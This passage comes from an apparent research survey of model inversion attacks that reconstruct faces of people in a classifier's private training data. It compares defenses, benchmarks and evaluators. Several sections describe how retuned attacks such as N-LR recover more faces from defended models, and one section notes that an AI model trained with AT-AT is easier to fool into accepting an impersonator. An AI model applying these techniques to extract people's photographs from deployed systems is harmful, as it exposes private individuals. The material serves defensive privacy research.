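Their conclusion is plausible, but Ho and colleagues' objection applies to the robust evaluator too. An adversarially trained target and an adversarially trained evaluator were trained on the same people in the same unusual way, so they may share mistakes as well as useful features. FaceNet, which is trained on other data, gives mixed support. Standard PPA's reconstructions from the undefended FaceScrub model were at a distance of 0.81 from the private photographs. Those from the weaker adversarially trained model were closer,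 at 0.76, and those from the stronger one were farther away, at 0.85. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and use the disagreement to measure how much a result depends on the evaluator.

### Whether the retuned attacks still break the defenses

The retuned attacks' gain could come from fooling the standard evaluator more often. N-LR, the version of PPA with a negatively smoothed loss and larger steps, keeps raising the target's score long after the model is confident, which might favor meaningless patterns over a better likeness. If so, the gain should largely disappear under the robust evaluator.

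The gains from adaptive attacks persist under the robust evaluator. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 defended with NegLS, N-LR raised attack accuracy from 6.9% to 47.6% under this evaluator, about the same factor as under the standard one. The result is slightly higher than the 46.3% that standard PPA achieved on the undefended model. FaceNet distance, which does not depend on the evaluator, also fell from 1.22 to 0.80. For Trap-MID, robust accuracy rose from 23.2% to 65.5% and FaceNet distance fell from 0.980 to 0.777. Getting better at fooling one particular network is unlikely to produce all these changes.

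The robust scores also lead to a different estimate of how much protection remains. Each gap below is the undefended model's robust accuracy minus the defended model's under the same attack.

| Target model | Robust accuracy, standard PPA | Robust accuracy, N-LR | Gap, standard PPA | Gap, N-LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.3% | 76.4% | – | – |
| BiDO | 49.4% | 65.7% | −3 points | 11 points |
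| Trap-MID | 23.2% | 65.5% | 23 points | 11 points |
| RoLSS | 47.0% | 58.1% | −1 point | 18 points |
| MIDRE | 34.3% | 55.2% | 12 points | 21 points |
| NegLS | 6.9% | 47.6% | 39 points | 29 points |
| Weakened skip connections | 35.0% | 46.9% | 11 points | 30 points |
| MID | 21.9% | 35.8% | 24 points | 41 points |
| TL-DMI | 13.1% | 33.8% | 33 points | 43 points |

Every defended model in the table leaks more under the retuned attack. But the gap with the undefended model narrows only for NegLS and Trap-MID, which also lost the most under the standard evaluator. It widens for the other six defenses, including TL-DMI, because N-LR gains even more against the undefended model. Under the standard evaluator, TL-DMI's gap had shrunk from 67 points to 51. Retuning therefore exposes NegLS and Trap-MID under both evaluators, but weakens TL-DMI's relative protection only under the standard one.

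The NegLS result also holds on the FaceScrub DenseNet-169, where robust accuracy rose from 13.8% to 60.4%. Making the same changes to IF-GMI raised robust accuracy from 5.3% to 34.2% on the ResNet-152. On the CelebA ResNet-152, where the standard evaluator had shown almost no gain against NegLS, robust accuracy also hardly changed, from 33.3% to 34.6%. Against Trap-MID on CelebA, it rose from 9.7% to 28.0%. Under N-LR, MID again did worse than no defense on CelebA, at 70.2% compared with 66.2%.

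### What people see

Human judgments are expensive, but they avoid the problem that images optimized against one classifier can fool another. In the MIBench survey of 60 FaceScrub identities by Qiu and colleagues, people picked 56% of PPA's images and only 33% of PLG-MI's, although their attack accuracy was almost the same.

The white-box version of Mirror had an attack accuracy of only 34.8%, but people picked 49.3% of its images, far more than PLG-MI's. FaceNet distance ranked the two attacks in the opposite order from people, at 1.05 for Mirror and 0.73 for PLG-MI, so it cannot replace human judgment either. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining several measures, because no single one establishes that an inversion succeeded.

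Participants may have chosen images partly for their realism, since PPA and Mirror both use a StyleGAN generator and PLG-MI does not. But realism alone was not enough, since people picked only 6.6% of the images from C2FMI, a black-box attack whose images were about as realistic as PPA's by FID.

Most other surveys in this field ask people to compare two sets of images, which can rank attacks or defenses but cannot show whether anyone would recognize the person. In the label-only LOKT study, Nguyen and colleagues found that people preferred LOKT's images to BREP-MI's 64.3% of the time. In the original TL-DMI study, Ho and colleagues asked ten people to compare KED-MI's reconstructions from a TL-DMI model and a BiDO model for each of 300 identities. TL-DMI protected better than BiDO according to both this comparison and attack accuracy.

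*Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024), which introduced MIDRE, reports a much smaller gap between the two defenses. When people compared PPA's reconstructions from two ResNet-101 models trained on FaceScrub, 509 votes went to the MIDRE images and 537 to the TL-DMI images. The paper counts the lower number as a win for MIDRE, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The standard evaluator, by contrast, puts the two defenses 30 points apart on a ResNet-152. Like Gemini's scores, the near tie suggests that TL-DMI hides less from a human observer than its low attack accuracy implies.

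A yes-or-no question about identity, like the one Ho and colleagues asked their four raters, would measure leakage more directly. Smith and colleagues scored their retuned attacks only with neural networks, so it is still unknown how many of the faces recovered from models defended with NegLS and Trap-MID a person would recognize.

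## Benchmarks that compare attacks and defenses under common settings

Published results for one defense can differ by tens of percentage points, even when two studies use the same attack and the same kind of evaluator. Each team trains its own target models, crops its own images and decides how long to run the attack. Two large benchmarks try to fix these choices so that differences in the results come from the methods. MIBench covers attacks on image classifiers and seven defenses, while a 2025 study covers a wider range of reconstruction attacks but very few defenses.

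### The design of MIBench

Qiu and colleagues first posted MIBench in October 2024, and a later revision includes SSD, the output filter published in 2025. They built the benchmark because researchers had trouble reproducing one another's results. Published code often needed incompatible software, and some teams had not released their trained models. Researchers also compared new methods with only a few others, usually at the one image size the new methods' designers had chosen.

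The toolbox has four modules:

- The data module crops and resizes the images, splits the private photographs into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and trains the classifiers.
- The attack module trains a generator if the attack needs one, then chooses latent vectors, optimizes them and, for some attacks, selects the best final images.
- The defense module changes how a classifier is trained, without altering the rest of the training code.
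- The evaluation module computes nine scores. These are top-1 and top-5 attack accuracy, feature distance in the evaluator and in FaceNet, FID, and four measures of how well the reconstructions cover the variety in each person's photographs.

The 19 methods are 12 attacks and seven defenses. The attacks include GMI, KED-MI, PLG-MI, LOMMA, PPA, IF-GMI, BREP-MI and LOKT. The defenses are MID, BiDO, NegLS, TL-DMI, two-stage training (from the RoLSS paper), Purifier and SSD. Trap-MID, MIDRE and PPDG-MI are missing, though Qiu and colleagues plan to add PPDG-MI.

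The main experiments use FFHQ as the public data and FaceScrub as the private data, with five reconstructions per person. The low-resolution target is an IR-152 that takes 64×64-pixel images, and its evaluator is a ResNet-50. The high-resolution target is a ResNet-152 that takes 224×224-pixel images, and its evaluator is an Inception-v3.

Most attacks took around 100 seconds per person. VMI took 5,910 seconds, and RLB-MI, a black-box attack based on reinforcement learning, took 10,633 seconds. At that rate, RLB-MI would need about 65 days to attack all 530 people in FaceScrub, so the researchers tested VMI and RLB-MI separately on 100 people from CelebA. RLB-MI reached 78.0% attack accuracy and VMI reached 16.8%.

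Shared code does not guarantee that every method performs as well as it can. Purifier had no public code, so Qiu and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. They also found that the black-box version of the Mirror attack produced visibly distorted faces, even though its attack accuracy was 61.1%. They traced the distortion to the genetic algorithm, which was damaging StyleGAN's $w$ vectors. When they searched over $z$ instead, the faces looked normal.

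The ranking of attacks also depends on the task. PLG-MI's attack accuracy was 92.6% on FaceScrub but 21.6% on a dog-breed classifier at the same resolution. KED-MI's accuracy was higher on dogs (60.6%) than on faces (25.2%), and PPA's was about 91% on both.

### Defenses on a highly accurate model

Qiu and colleagues tested defenses at high resolution by running PPA against ResNet-152 classifiers for the first 100 people in FaceScrub. They trained each defense at two strengths. Cells with two figures list the weaker setting first.

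| Defense | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.2% | 0.59 |
| MID | 96.7%, 95.6% | 100.0%, 99.0% | 0.52, 0.53 |
| BiDO | 98.0%, 97.4% | 98.6%, 96.8% | 0.55, 0.59 |
| NegLS | 96.7%, 96.4% | 97.1%, 94.9% | 0.52, 0.56 |
| TL-DMI | 97.6%, 97.5% | 99.4%, 98.2% | 0.51, 0.56 |
| Two-stage training | 96.8%, 95.9% | 85.7%, 86.1% | 0.71, 0.71 |

The defenses MID, BiDO, NegLS and TL-DMI gave essentially no protection. For seven of the eight models trained with them, the reconstructions were closer to the private photographs than the reconstructions from the undefended model were. Two-stage training, which removes skip connections partway through training, lowered attack accuracy by about 11 points.

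Qiu and colleagues conclude that all the training-time defenses fail on this model, even with the recommended parameters. That conclusion is too strong for NegLS, because they used smoothing factors of −0.005 and −0.01, while the NegLS paper's main experiments used −0.05. Their test therefore provides little evidence about the defense at its intended strength. The high-resolution version of two-stage training was also mild, since it removed or almost fully suppressed one skip connection, compared with three in the low-resolution tests.

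Another problem with the two-stage training result is that two distance measures conflict. Measured with FaceNet, reconstructions from the two-stage models were farther from the private photographs than those from the undefended model. Measured with the evaluator's own features, they were closer, at about 145 compared with 308. PPA's distance by this second measure was 168 in MIBench's main high-resolution comparison. Qiu and colleagues may therefore have scored the two-stage models with a different evaluator than the one used for the rest of the table, in which case the 11-point drop is unreliable. The FaceNet result still suggests some protection.

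In MIBench's low-resolution tests on the same 100 people, TL-DMI reduced attack accuracy more than any other defense tested, but it was ineffective in another setting.

### Defenses on less accurate models

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the defenses failed because the models they tested had high test accuracy, so they repeated the PPA test on less accurate models.

| Defense | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
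|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 68.6% | 0.77 |
| MID | 88.2% | 56.8% | 0.76 |
| BiDO | 88.6% | 58.2% | 0.79 |
| TL-DMI | 89.2% | 31.6% | 0.90 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by more than half, and the reconstructed faces resembled the targets less, as measured by FaceNet distance. The evidence for MID and BiDO is weak. They lowered attack accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but they also lowered test accuracy by about four points, and FaceNet distance barely changed.

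In a separate check of NegLS, the researchers controlled for test accuracy by stopping the undefended model's training early, which left it slightly less accurate than the defended one (86.1% compared with 86.9%). NegLS cut PPA's attack accuracy from 82.6% to 32.0% and raised FaceNet distance from 0.84 to 1.11. In a second check, on small CelebA images, it cut GMI's attack accuracy from 6.8% to 0.5%. The defended model had higher test accuracy in both checks, so lower test accuracy cannot explain either drop.

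Qiu and colleagues conclude that leakage is strongly tied to a model's accuracy, and that current defenses cannot reduce it without making the model worse. They also attacked low-resolution ResNet-152 models with different test accuracies. Most attacks recovered more from the more accurate models, and this trend was steadier for PPA and PLG-MI than for GMI and KED-MI.

The trend is harder to see across MIBench's high-resolution experiments. These are the results of PPA on undefended FaceScrub models:

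| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 100 people | 98.5% | 97.2% | 0.59 |
| MaxViT | 94.6% | 52.2% | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152, main comparison | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| ResNet-152, less accurate models | 92.2% | 68.6% | 0.77 |
| Model from the NegLS check | 86.1% | 82.6% | 0.84 |

Attack accuracy does not follow test accuracy. Two ResNet-152 results with the same test accuracy differ by 23 points in attack accuracy, and MaxViT, the second most accurate model, has the lowest attack accuracy. FaceNet distance fits the claim much better, since it is lowest for the most accurate model, highest for the least accurate, and almost identical for the three in between. The evaluator probably causes much of the disagreement between the two metrics, because MaxViT is a very different network and the evaluator may recognize fewer of the features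 it relies on.

High test accuracy may also reflect something else that increases leakage, such as the pretraining data. In the early-stopping test by Ho and colleagues, lowering an undefended network's test accuracy did not reduce its leakage. Zhou and colleagues report a defense that reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy. LoFt, which restricts a network's internal features to fewer independent directions, cut attack accuracy on a FaceScrub IR-152 model from 82.2% to 13.0%, while test accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.1%. The protection depended on a strict limit, and attack accuracy rose back to 77.8% when the features had 512 dimensions.

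### Why TL-DMI scores 99.4% in one study and 15.1% in another

Smith and colleagues also ran standard PPA against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub with the TL-DMI defense. Their attack accuracy was 15.1%, while the highest figure in MIBench is 99.4%. The two studies used nominally the same attack, dataset, architecture and defense, but differed in most other respects.

| | MIBench, high accuracy | MIBench, lower accuracy | Smith and colleagues |
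|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, undefended | 97.2% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Attack accuracy, TL-DMI | 99.4% | 31.6% | 15.1% |
| FaceNet distance, TL-DMI | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Test accuracy, TL-DMI | 97.6% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Frozen layers | 40% of layers | 40% of layers | First 6 layers |
| Pretraining data | Not named | Not named | ImageNet |
| People in the dataset | 100 | Not stated | 530, of whom 100 attacked |
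| Optimization steps | Not stated | Not stated | 50 |

Frozen layers are unlikely to be the main cause. Qiu and colleagues froze the same share of the network in both tests, yet the results differed by 68 points. The layer counts in the two studies are also hard to compare, because a "layer" can mean a single convolution or a block of them.

Most of the gap is associated with test accuracy. When both models have a test accuracy of about 89%, the difference in attack accuracy shrinks from 84 points to 16. The MIBench figure of 31.6% is also close to the 32% and 34% that two other studies measured with PPA on a ResNet-101, so the 99.4% result is the unusual one. But the early-stopping experiment by Ho and colleagues makes it doubtful that accuracy itself is the cause. The cause is probably whatever made the MIBench model so accurate.

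The choice of pretraining data could matter a great deal for this defense, because the frozen layers never change after pretraining, and layers pretrained on faces help the attacker more than layers pretrained on ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues say that all their defenses start from the same pretrained model, but they do not name its training data. Pretraining on faces would be consistent with the 97.6% test accuracy. But Ho and colleagues found a difference of only 8 points between ImageNet and face pretraining, so the effect would have to be much larger here to explain the gap by itself.

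**The number of people** affects both the model and the score. Separating 100 people is easier than separating 530, which would raise test accuracy. If the evaluator also chooses among only 100 people, it is more likely to identify the right person from a rough likeness. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FaceNet distance also differs by a factor of two, and it does not depend on how many people the evaluator chooses among.

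**The attack budget** is the remaining candidate, and MIBench has direct evidence of its importance. In a low-resolution test, Qiu and colleagues varied how many latent vectors PPA optimized per person and for how many steps:

| Latent vectors | Steps | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 43.3% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 49.6% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 600 | 84.4% | 0.66 |

Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 600 nearly doubled attack accuracy, while more than doubling the number of latent vectors added only six points. PPA also scored 84.4% in MIBench's main low-resolution comparison, which suggests that the comparison used the 600-step attack.

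More steps, like larger ones, may help by letting the search move farther from its starting face. The retuned attack of Smith and colleagues recovered 45.9% from the same TL-DMI model in 50 steps, so their standard result understated the leakage. But 50 steps were enough to recover 82.3% from their undefended model, so a longer attack alone probably would not raise recovery from TL-DMI to 99.4%.

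The most plausible explanation is a combination of different pretraining, fewer people and perhaps a longer attack. Researchers could test this by pretraining TL-DMI models on ImageNet or faces, training them on 100 or 530 people, and attacking each model for both 50 and 600 steps. Until then, neither figure can be assumed to hold for TL-DMI in general. The 99.4% result shows, however, that freezing 40% of the layers does not protect every model.

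### The 2025 systematization of reconstruction attacks

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), set a stricter goal for the attacker. They define a data reconstruction attack as an attempt to recover the training dataset itself, not just a typical image of each class. An attack takes a target model and some extra knowledge, and returns a dataset of the same size as the original. Without this size limit, an attacker could output every possible image and claim to have recovered the whole dataset. The attacker may generate more images and keep the best, but may not use the private data to choose them.

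They describe the extra knowledge along three dimensions:

- whether the training data are fixed or the model is updated with new data during the attack
- whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access
- whether the attacker has no other data, data similar to the private set, or data from the same distribution

Wen and colleagues reject evaluator accuracy as a measure. They show images that look like random noise but that an evaluator assigns to the intended class with more than 90% confidence. They use FID to compare whole datasets, and two further scores to compare individual images. For each reconstruction $x_i$, they find the most similar private photograph $m(x_i)$ of the same class. The first score is the average distance between the two, and the second is the share of private photographs that are the best match for at least one reconstruction:

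$$\text{S-Dis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i, m(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\big|\{m(x_1), \dots, m(x_n)\}\big|}{n}$$

Suppose there are five private photographs and five reconstructions. If four reconstructions are most similar to the first photograph and one to the third, coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Coverage therefore penalizes an attack that produces the same good image repeatedly.

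The study compares ten attacks, seven of which appear below with results for a VGG-16 classifier trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. The image-level score is SSIM, which measures structural similarity between two images, and higher values mean a closer match. MI-Face is the 2015 pixel-by-pixel attack, and DeepDream adds a smoothness penalty to it. DeepInversion also matches statistics that the classifier stores about its training data. Inv-Alignment trains a network to turn output scores back into images.

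| Attack | FID | SSIM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | 85 | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| GMI | 93 | 0.162 | 38.3% |
| KED-MI | 98 | 0.167 | 18.9% |
| DeepInversion | 235 | 0.153 | 22.5% |
| MI-Face | 337 | 0.023 | 54.8% |
| Inv-Alignment | 358 | 0.328 | 7.9% |
| DeepDream | 370 | 0.346 | 6.8% |

No single metric ranks the attacks sensibly. The three attacks that use a GAN have by far the best FID, which agrees with how the images look, but DeepDream has the best SSIM even though Wen and colleagues describe its CelebA images as poor. MI-Face has the highest coverage despite the lowest SSIM, because coverage counts the most similar photograph even when the similarity is negligible.

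The researchers therefore used GPT-4o as a judge too. They trained classifiers on six datasets of between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs, and asked GPT-4o which of the six resulting reconstructions looked most like a given private photograph. For PLG-MI, the reconstruction from the smallest dataset won the majority vote for 325 of 1,000 photographs, and the one from the largest dataset won for 68. FID, by contrast, was better for the largest dataset (85) than for the smallest (128). The smallest dataset has only one photograph per person, so a reconstruction that resembles the person also resembles that photograph. With 20 photographs per person, an attack that recovers a typical face is less likely to match any particular photograph.

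Wen and colleagues pretrained classifiers on separate data before training them on the private photographs. GPT-4o chose the reconstructions from the pretrained models for at least 983 of 1,000 photographs at every dataset size. They did not test TL-DMI, but the result bears on the TL-DMI puzzle because it supports the idea that pretraining can greatly increase leakage.

The researchers also checked whether attacks extract information from the model or just produce plausible images. They trained a classifier on photographs, some with a black square in the corner. GMI and DeepInversion clearly reproduced the square, but Inv-Alignment did not, even when its own training images included it. This test has an advantage over scoring faces because the researchers know exactly which feature was in the classifier's training data and can see whether the attack reproduces it.

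The study tests only three defenses, which are MID, differential privacy and pruning (removing many of a network's connections). MID and differential privacy made reconstructions worse in most but not all cases. Pruning also made them worse, usually while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. The study measured protection mainly with FID, which had given different results from GPT-4o on which models leaked more. It leaves out the PPA and IF-GMI attacks and all of the newer defenses, including NegLS, TL-DMI and Trap-MID, so it doesn't show how well those defenses work.

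### What common settings control for

According to Zhou and colleagues, MIBench removes much of the variation that makes published results hard to compare, since every method can use the same target models and public images. This makes it good for comparing attacks on a given model. Comparing defenses is harder, because each defense produces a different model, and the attack settings that suit one may not suit another.

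If the evaluator is reliable, PPA's high success rates on the highly accurate models show that MID, BiDO, NegLS and TL-DMI failed there at the settings tested. On less accurate models, PPA's success rates of 31.6% against TL-DMI and 32.0% against NegLS are only lower bounds on what an attack could achieve, and a version of PPA tuned to each defense might recover far more.

Using the same attack on every defense can also rank them incorrectly. In the FaceScrub tests by Smith and colleagues, the NegLS model leaked less than the TL-DMI model under standard PPA but more under the retuned attack. The target models and the evaluator were the same in both tests, so a benchmark that also fixed the attack settings would have reported only the first ranking.

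A benchmark also needs to set the strength of each defense carefully. It can use the parameters from the original papers, or adjust them until all the defended models are equally accurate. MIBench's high-resolution test did neither for NegLS and used a smoothing factor five to ten times weaker than the original paper's. MIBench's separate NegLS check is more informative because the defended and undefended models had nearly equal test accuracy.

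MIBench contains most of what an adaptive test needs, including several losses, surrogate models and an adjustable number of steps. Qiu and colleagues varied the losses and surrogates only on an undefended model, and varied the number of steps only at low resolution. Running the same variations on every defended model, and adding steps until the attack stops improving, would give a much better estimate of how much each model leaks.

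## Which protection survives, and whether adversarial robustness explains it

Smith and colleagues tested 13 ways of training a classifier, and retuning the attack affected anti-adversarial training (AT-AT) the least. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, standard PPA had an attack accuracy of 5.8% against the AT-AT model, and the two retuned versions had 4.9% and 4.6%. Across both datasets and architectures, no version of PPA exceeded 10.9% against AT-AT models. The FaceScrub model still labeled 94.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 94.3% for the undefended one.

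IF-GMI recovered somewhat more against AT-AT. Torp and colleagues found that 8.4% of its reconstructions succeeded on FaceScrub and 18.8% on CelebA, compared with 98.7% and 79.3% without a defense.

### How AT-AT trains a classifier

AT-AT reverses adversarial training. Suppose a training photograph shows Alice. The developer picks another person at random, say Bob, and uses a few gradient steps to find a faint pattern that pushes the current model toward answering "Bob". Adversarial training typically adds a pattern that causes a mistake and teaches the model to answer "Alice" anyway. AT-AT teaches it to answer "Bob":

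$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y')\Big], \qquad y' \neq y$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the photograph $x$ with its correct label $y$. In the second term, $\delta$ is the faint pattern, $S$ limits its size, and $y'$ is the other person. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.04 for the FaceScrub ResNet-152, and the pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.04 brightness levels on a 255-level scale.

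The altered photograph still looks like Alice, so the model can learn the label "Bob" only from the pattern and comes to rely on invisible, non-robust features. Earlier research on adversarial examples found that such features generalize to new images, which is why the classifier remains accurate. These features give an attacker little help in reconstructing a recognizable face.

This protection comes with extreme vulnerability to adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted an image as correct only if the model still classified it correctly under all four. One of them, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores. The table shows accuracy for the FaceScrub ResNet-152 models.

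| Largest change per pixel, in brightness levels | Undefended, all four attacks | AT-AT, all four attacks | Undefended, Square Attack only | AT-AT, Square Attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 96.0% | 11.9% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| 0.13 | 89.9% | 0% | 95.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.64 | 12.2% | 0% | 89.4% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

An attacker who has the weights and can change pixels by eight levels completely defeats both the undefended model and the AT-AT model, so AT-AT does not make the model more vulnerable in that case. The difference between the models matters more when the attacker sees only scores. With pixel changes of less than one level, such an attacker leaves the undefended model 89.4% accurate and the AT-AT model 10.1% accurate. In an access control system, this vulnerability could make it much easier to pass as someone else.

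Training is also less stable. Accuracy sometimes drops sharply in later epochs, so Torp and colleagues save the model whenever it reaches a preset accuracy range.

### Why its designers call it a causal tool

Torp and colleagues introduced AT-AT both as a defense and as a way to test whether non-robust features cause privacy. The same three researchers later called it a causal instrument in Smith et al. and said it is not a practical defense.

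The causal claim comes from an experiment in which Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and randomly assigned half of them to use the AT-AT term. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it, and the average FaceNet distance rose from 0.79 to 1.22. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain a gap that large.

The experiment shows that the added term reduces leakage under PPA, but not how. The term may remove visible features from the model, or it may mainly spoil the gradients that PPA follows. The failure of IF-GMI, PPDG-MI and the retuned attacks makes the second explanation less likely, but these attacks also follow the target model's gradients, so they could fail for the same reason.

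A more specific test would use AlignMI, the add-on that averages gradients over altered copies of an image. Its random pixel noise is hundreds of times larger than the patterns AT-AT trains on, so averaging might cancel the patterns' influence and expose any visible features underneath. A label-only attack would also be a useful test because it needs no gradients.

Torp and colleagues describe the fragility as a drawback that can be tuned, but their comparison of five weights offers little support for that. Even with the smallest weight, 0.01, the model had no robust accuracy at a change of 0.13 levels. Leakage ranged from 4.9% to 9.9% and did not fall steadily as the weight increased. The comparison therefore includes no model that gives up only some of its robustness for some privacy.

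### Evidence against the information explanation

MID and BiDO are based on the assumption that a model leaks because its features or outputs depend too much on the training photographs. Torp and colleagues challenge this assumption with three experiments.

BiDO penalizes HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. In FaceScrub ResNet-152 models, HSIC after each of the four main blocks was about 73.7 with BiDO, slightly higher than the undefended model's 71.7 to 72.7. TL-DMI and NegLS also had values close to the undefended model's, although they cut PPA's attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0% and 16.0%, respectively.

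The researchers then changed BiDO's weights until HSIC actually fell. The values after the first three blocks dropped to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3, but the defense became slightly worse, with attack accuracy at 81.5% compared with 78.0% for ordinary BiDO.

This is good evidence against HSIC as a measure of privacy, but weaker evidence about information in general. HSIC was 9.3 after the third block but still 71.8 after the fourth. Each block receives only the previous block's output, so the fourth cannot contain information about the photograph that the third has lost. HSIC therefore cannot be tracking the amount of information. Torp and colleagues note that BiDO uses an estimate of HSIC, and that better-tuned versions exist.

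**Random labels.** A network can memorize its training set even with shuffled labels. Torp and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 this way until it gave the assigned label for 99.6% of its training photographs, but it was right on only 0.1% of new ones. PPA's reconstructions from this model had a FaceNet distance of 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on the correct labels.

Memorizing photographs is therefore not enough for PPA to succeed. Each shuffled class contains photographs of many different people, so PPA has no typical face to find, but an attack designed to extract individual photographs might still succeed against such a model.

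The third experiment hid most of each photograph from the classifier. The researchers first trained a network with an adjustable weight for each pixel position and a penalty that pushed unhelpful weights to zero. They kept only the positions whose weights were not zero, 2.2% of the total, and blanked out the rest in every training photograph. They then trained a new ResNet-152 on these masked photographs.

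The new model had a test accuracy of 91.0%, and PPA reached an attack accuracy of 59.2% against it. PPA reached 63.4% against an undefended model whose training was stopped early, at 91.7% test accuracy. IF-GMI reached 86.0% against the new model and 88.6% against the undefended one. Deleting almost 98% of the pixels barely reduced leakage beyond what the lower test accuracy would explain.

Some theoretical guarantees would treat the deleted pixels as perfectly private because they limit any *unbiased* estimate of the training data. In effect, an unbiased estimate cannot use outside knowledge. PPA's generator supplies such knowledge because it has learned what faces look like, so it can fill in the deleted pixels. Torp and colleagues add that these guarantees may still be useful against attacks that try to recover exact photographs.

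The remaining 2.2% of pixels may also reveal more of the face than one would expect from so small a share. There are about 1,100 of them, as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail, and the training procedure selected them because they help identify people. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so an image can lose most of its pixels and still show much of the face.

Together, the experiments undermine three simple measures of dependence: HSIC, memorization and the share of pixels seen. They do not show that a model can reveal a face without containing information about it. Leakage seems to depend on which information the model uses, and Torp and colleagues argue that visible, robust features leak.

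### Predicting leakage from robustness

If robust features leak, a classifier that withstands small perturbations should be easier to invert. Torp and colleagues tested this with a regression on 18 models: undefended ones and ones trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. It predicts attack accuracy $\mu$ from test accuracy $A$ and from robust accuracy $R_\epsilon$ at three perturbation sizes:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 R_{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_{0.00001}$$

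The sizes are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.0025 is about 0.64 of a brightness level. The left-hand side of the equation keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Adding test accuracy barely improved the fit once the equation included robustness.

The researchers did not expect the pattern to hold for defenses that interfere with gradients. Smith and colleagues applied the published equation to 32 other models, including NegLS, Trap-MID, MIDRE, RoLSS, MixUp and adversarially trained models. Pseudo-$R^2$ fell to 0.317, with a typical error of 34 points. They suspected that the poor fit came from the attacks rather than the theory. They refitted the equation on 16 models of the original four kinds and tested it on the same 32 models.

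| How leakage was measured | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 other models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28.1 points |
| Strongest PPA variant, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 20.5 points |
| Standard PPA, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16.4 points |
| Strongest PPA variant, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 15.6 points |

The errors are more informative than pseudo-$R^2$, which can be high even when predictions are far from the measured values. In the first row, guessing the average attack accuracy for every model would give a typical error of about 19 points, so the equation did worse than that. In the last row, the same method would be off by about 26 points, so the equation is a real improvement.

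Most of that improvement comes from the robust evaluator. Once Smith and colleagues use it, retuning the attack lowers the error by less than one point. Eight of the 32 models and the evaluator itself are adversarially trained, so shared mistakes could explain some of the better fit.

The individual coefficients are also unstable. The coefficient for the smallest perturbation was +4.4 in the original regression, meaning that more robust models leak more, but it is −1.2 in the refitted equation for the last row. Test accuracy had hardly mattered in the original regression, but its coefficient is now 3.1, or 11.0 with the standard evaluator.

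MID probably explains part of this instability. For every other model used in the refit, robust accuracy at the smallest size is within six points of test accuracy, so there is little variation to learn from. Some of MID's apparent fragility comes from randomness, because its random layer can change the model's prediction from one query to the next, and AutoAttack counts an image as wrong if any of its four attacks produces an error. On the CelebA ResNet-152, MID was 72% to 73% accurate under each attack alone but 57.4% accurate under the combined score.

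Smith and colleagues leave AT-AT out of these tests because its training deliberately manipulates the predictor. If we put the FaceScrub AT-AT model's figures into the equation for the last row, the predicted attack accuracy is about 71%, but the measured accuracy is 4.2%. Because the coefficient is negative, AT-AT's fragility raises the prediction. A version fitted to all 52 models, including AT-AT, has a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.773 but holds out no models for testing.

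### Fragile models that still leak

Trap-MID is a clearer counterexample because the result does not depend on the details of the regression. The table covers FaceScrub models with almost no robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.0005. Its last column gives the highest attack accuracy among the three PPA variants, measured with the standard evaluator.

| Target model | Robust accuracy at 0.00001 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | Highest attack accuracy |
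|---|---|---|---|
| AT-AT, ResNet-152 | 11.9% | 0% | 5.8% |
| AT-AT, DenseNet-169 | 74.4% | 0% | 6.5% |
| TL-DMI, ResNet-152 | 83.6% | 0% | 45.9% |
| TL-DMI, DenseNet-169 | 91.0% | 0.5% | 67.4% |
| Trap-MID, DenseNet-169 | 90.4% | 0% | 84.3% |
| Trap-MID, ResNet-152 | 85.6% | 0% | 87.3% |

Among models with the same robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.0005, leakage ranges from 6% to 87%. Robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation size only partly distinguishes these models. At that size, the DenseNet-169 trained with AT-AT is not much less robust than the TL-DMI ResNet-152, yet it leaks far less.

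The likely reason is that robust accuracy measures whether an invisible change can alter the model's answer, not whether the model also contains visible features. A Trap-MID classifier has planted triggers that a small perturbation can exploit, but it still recognizes people by their faces, which a face reconstruction can exploit. Low robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model protects privacy.

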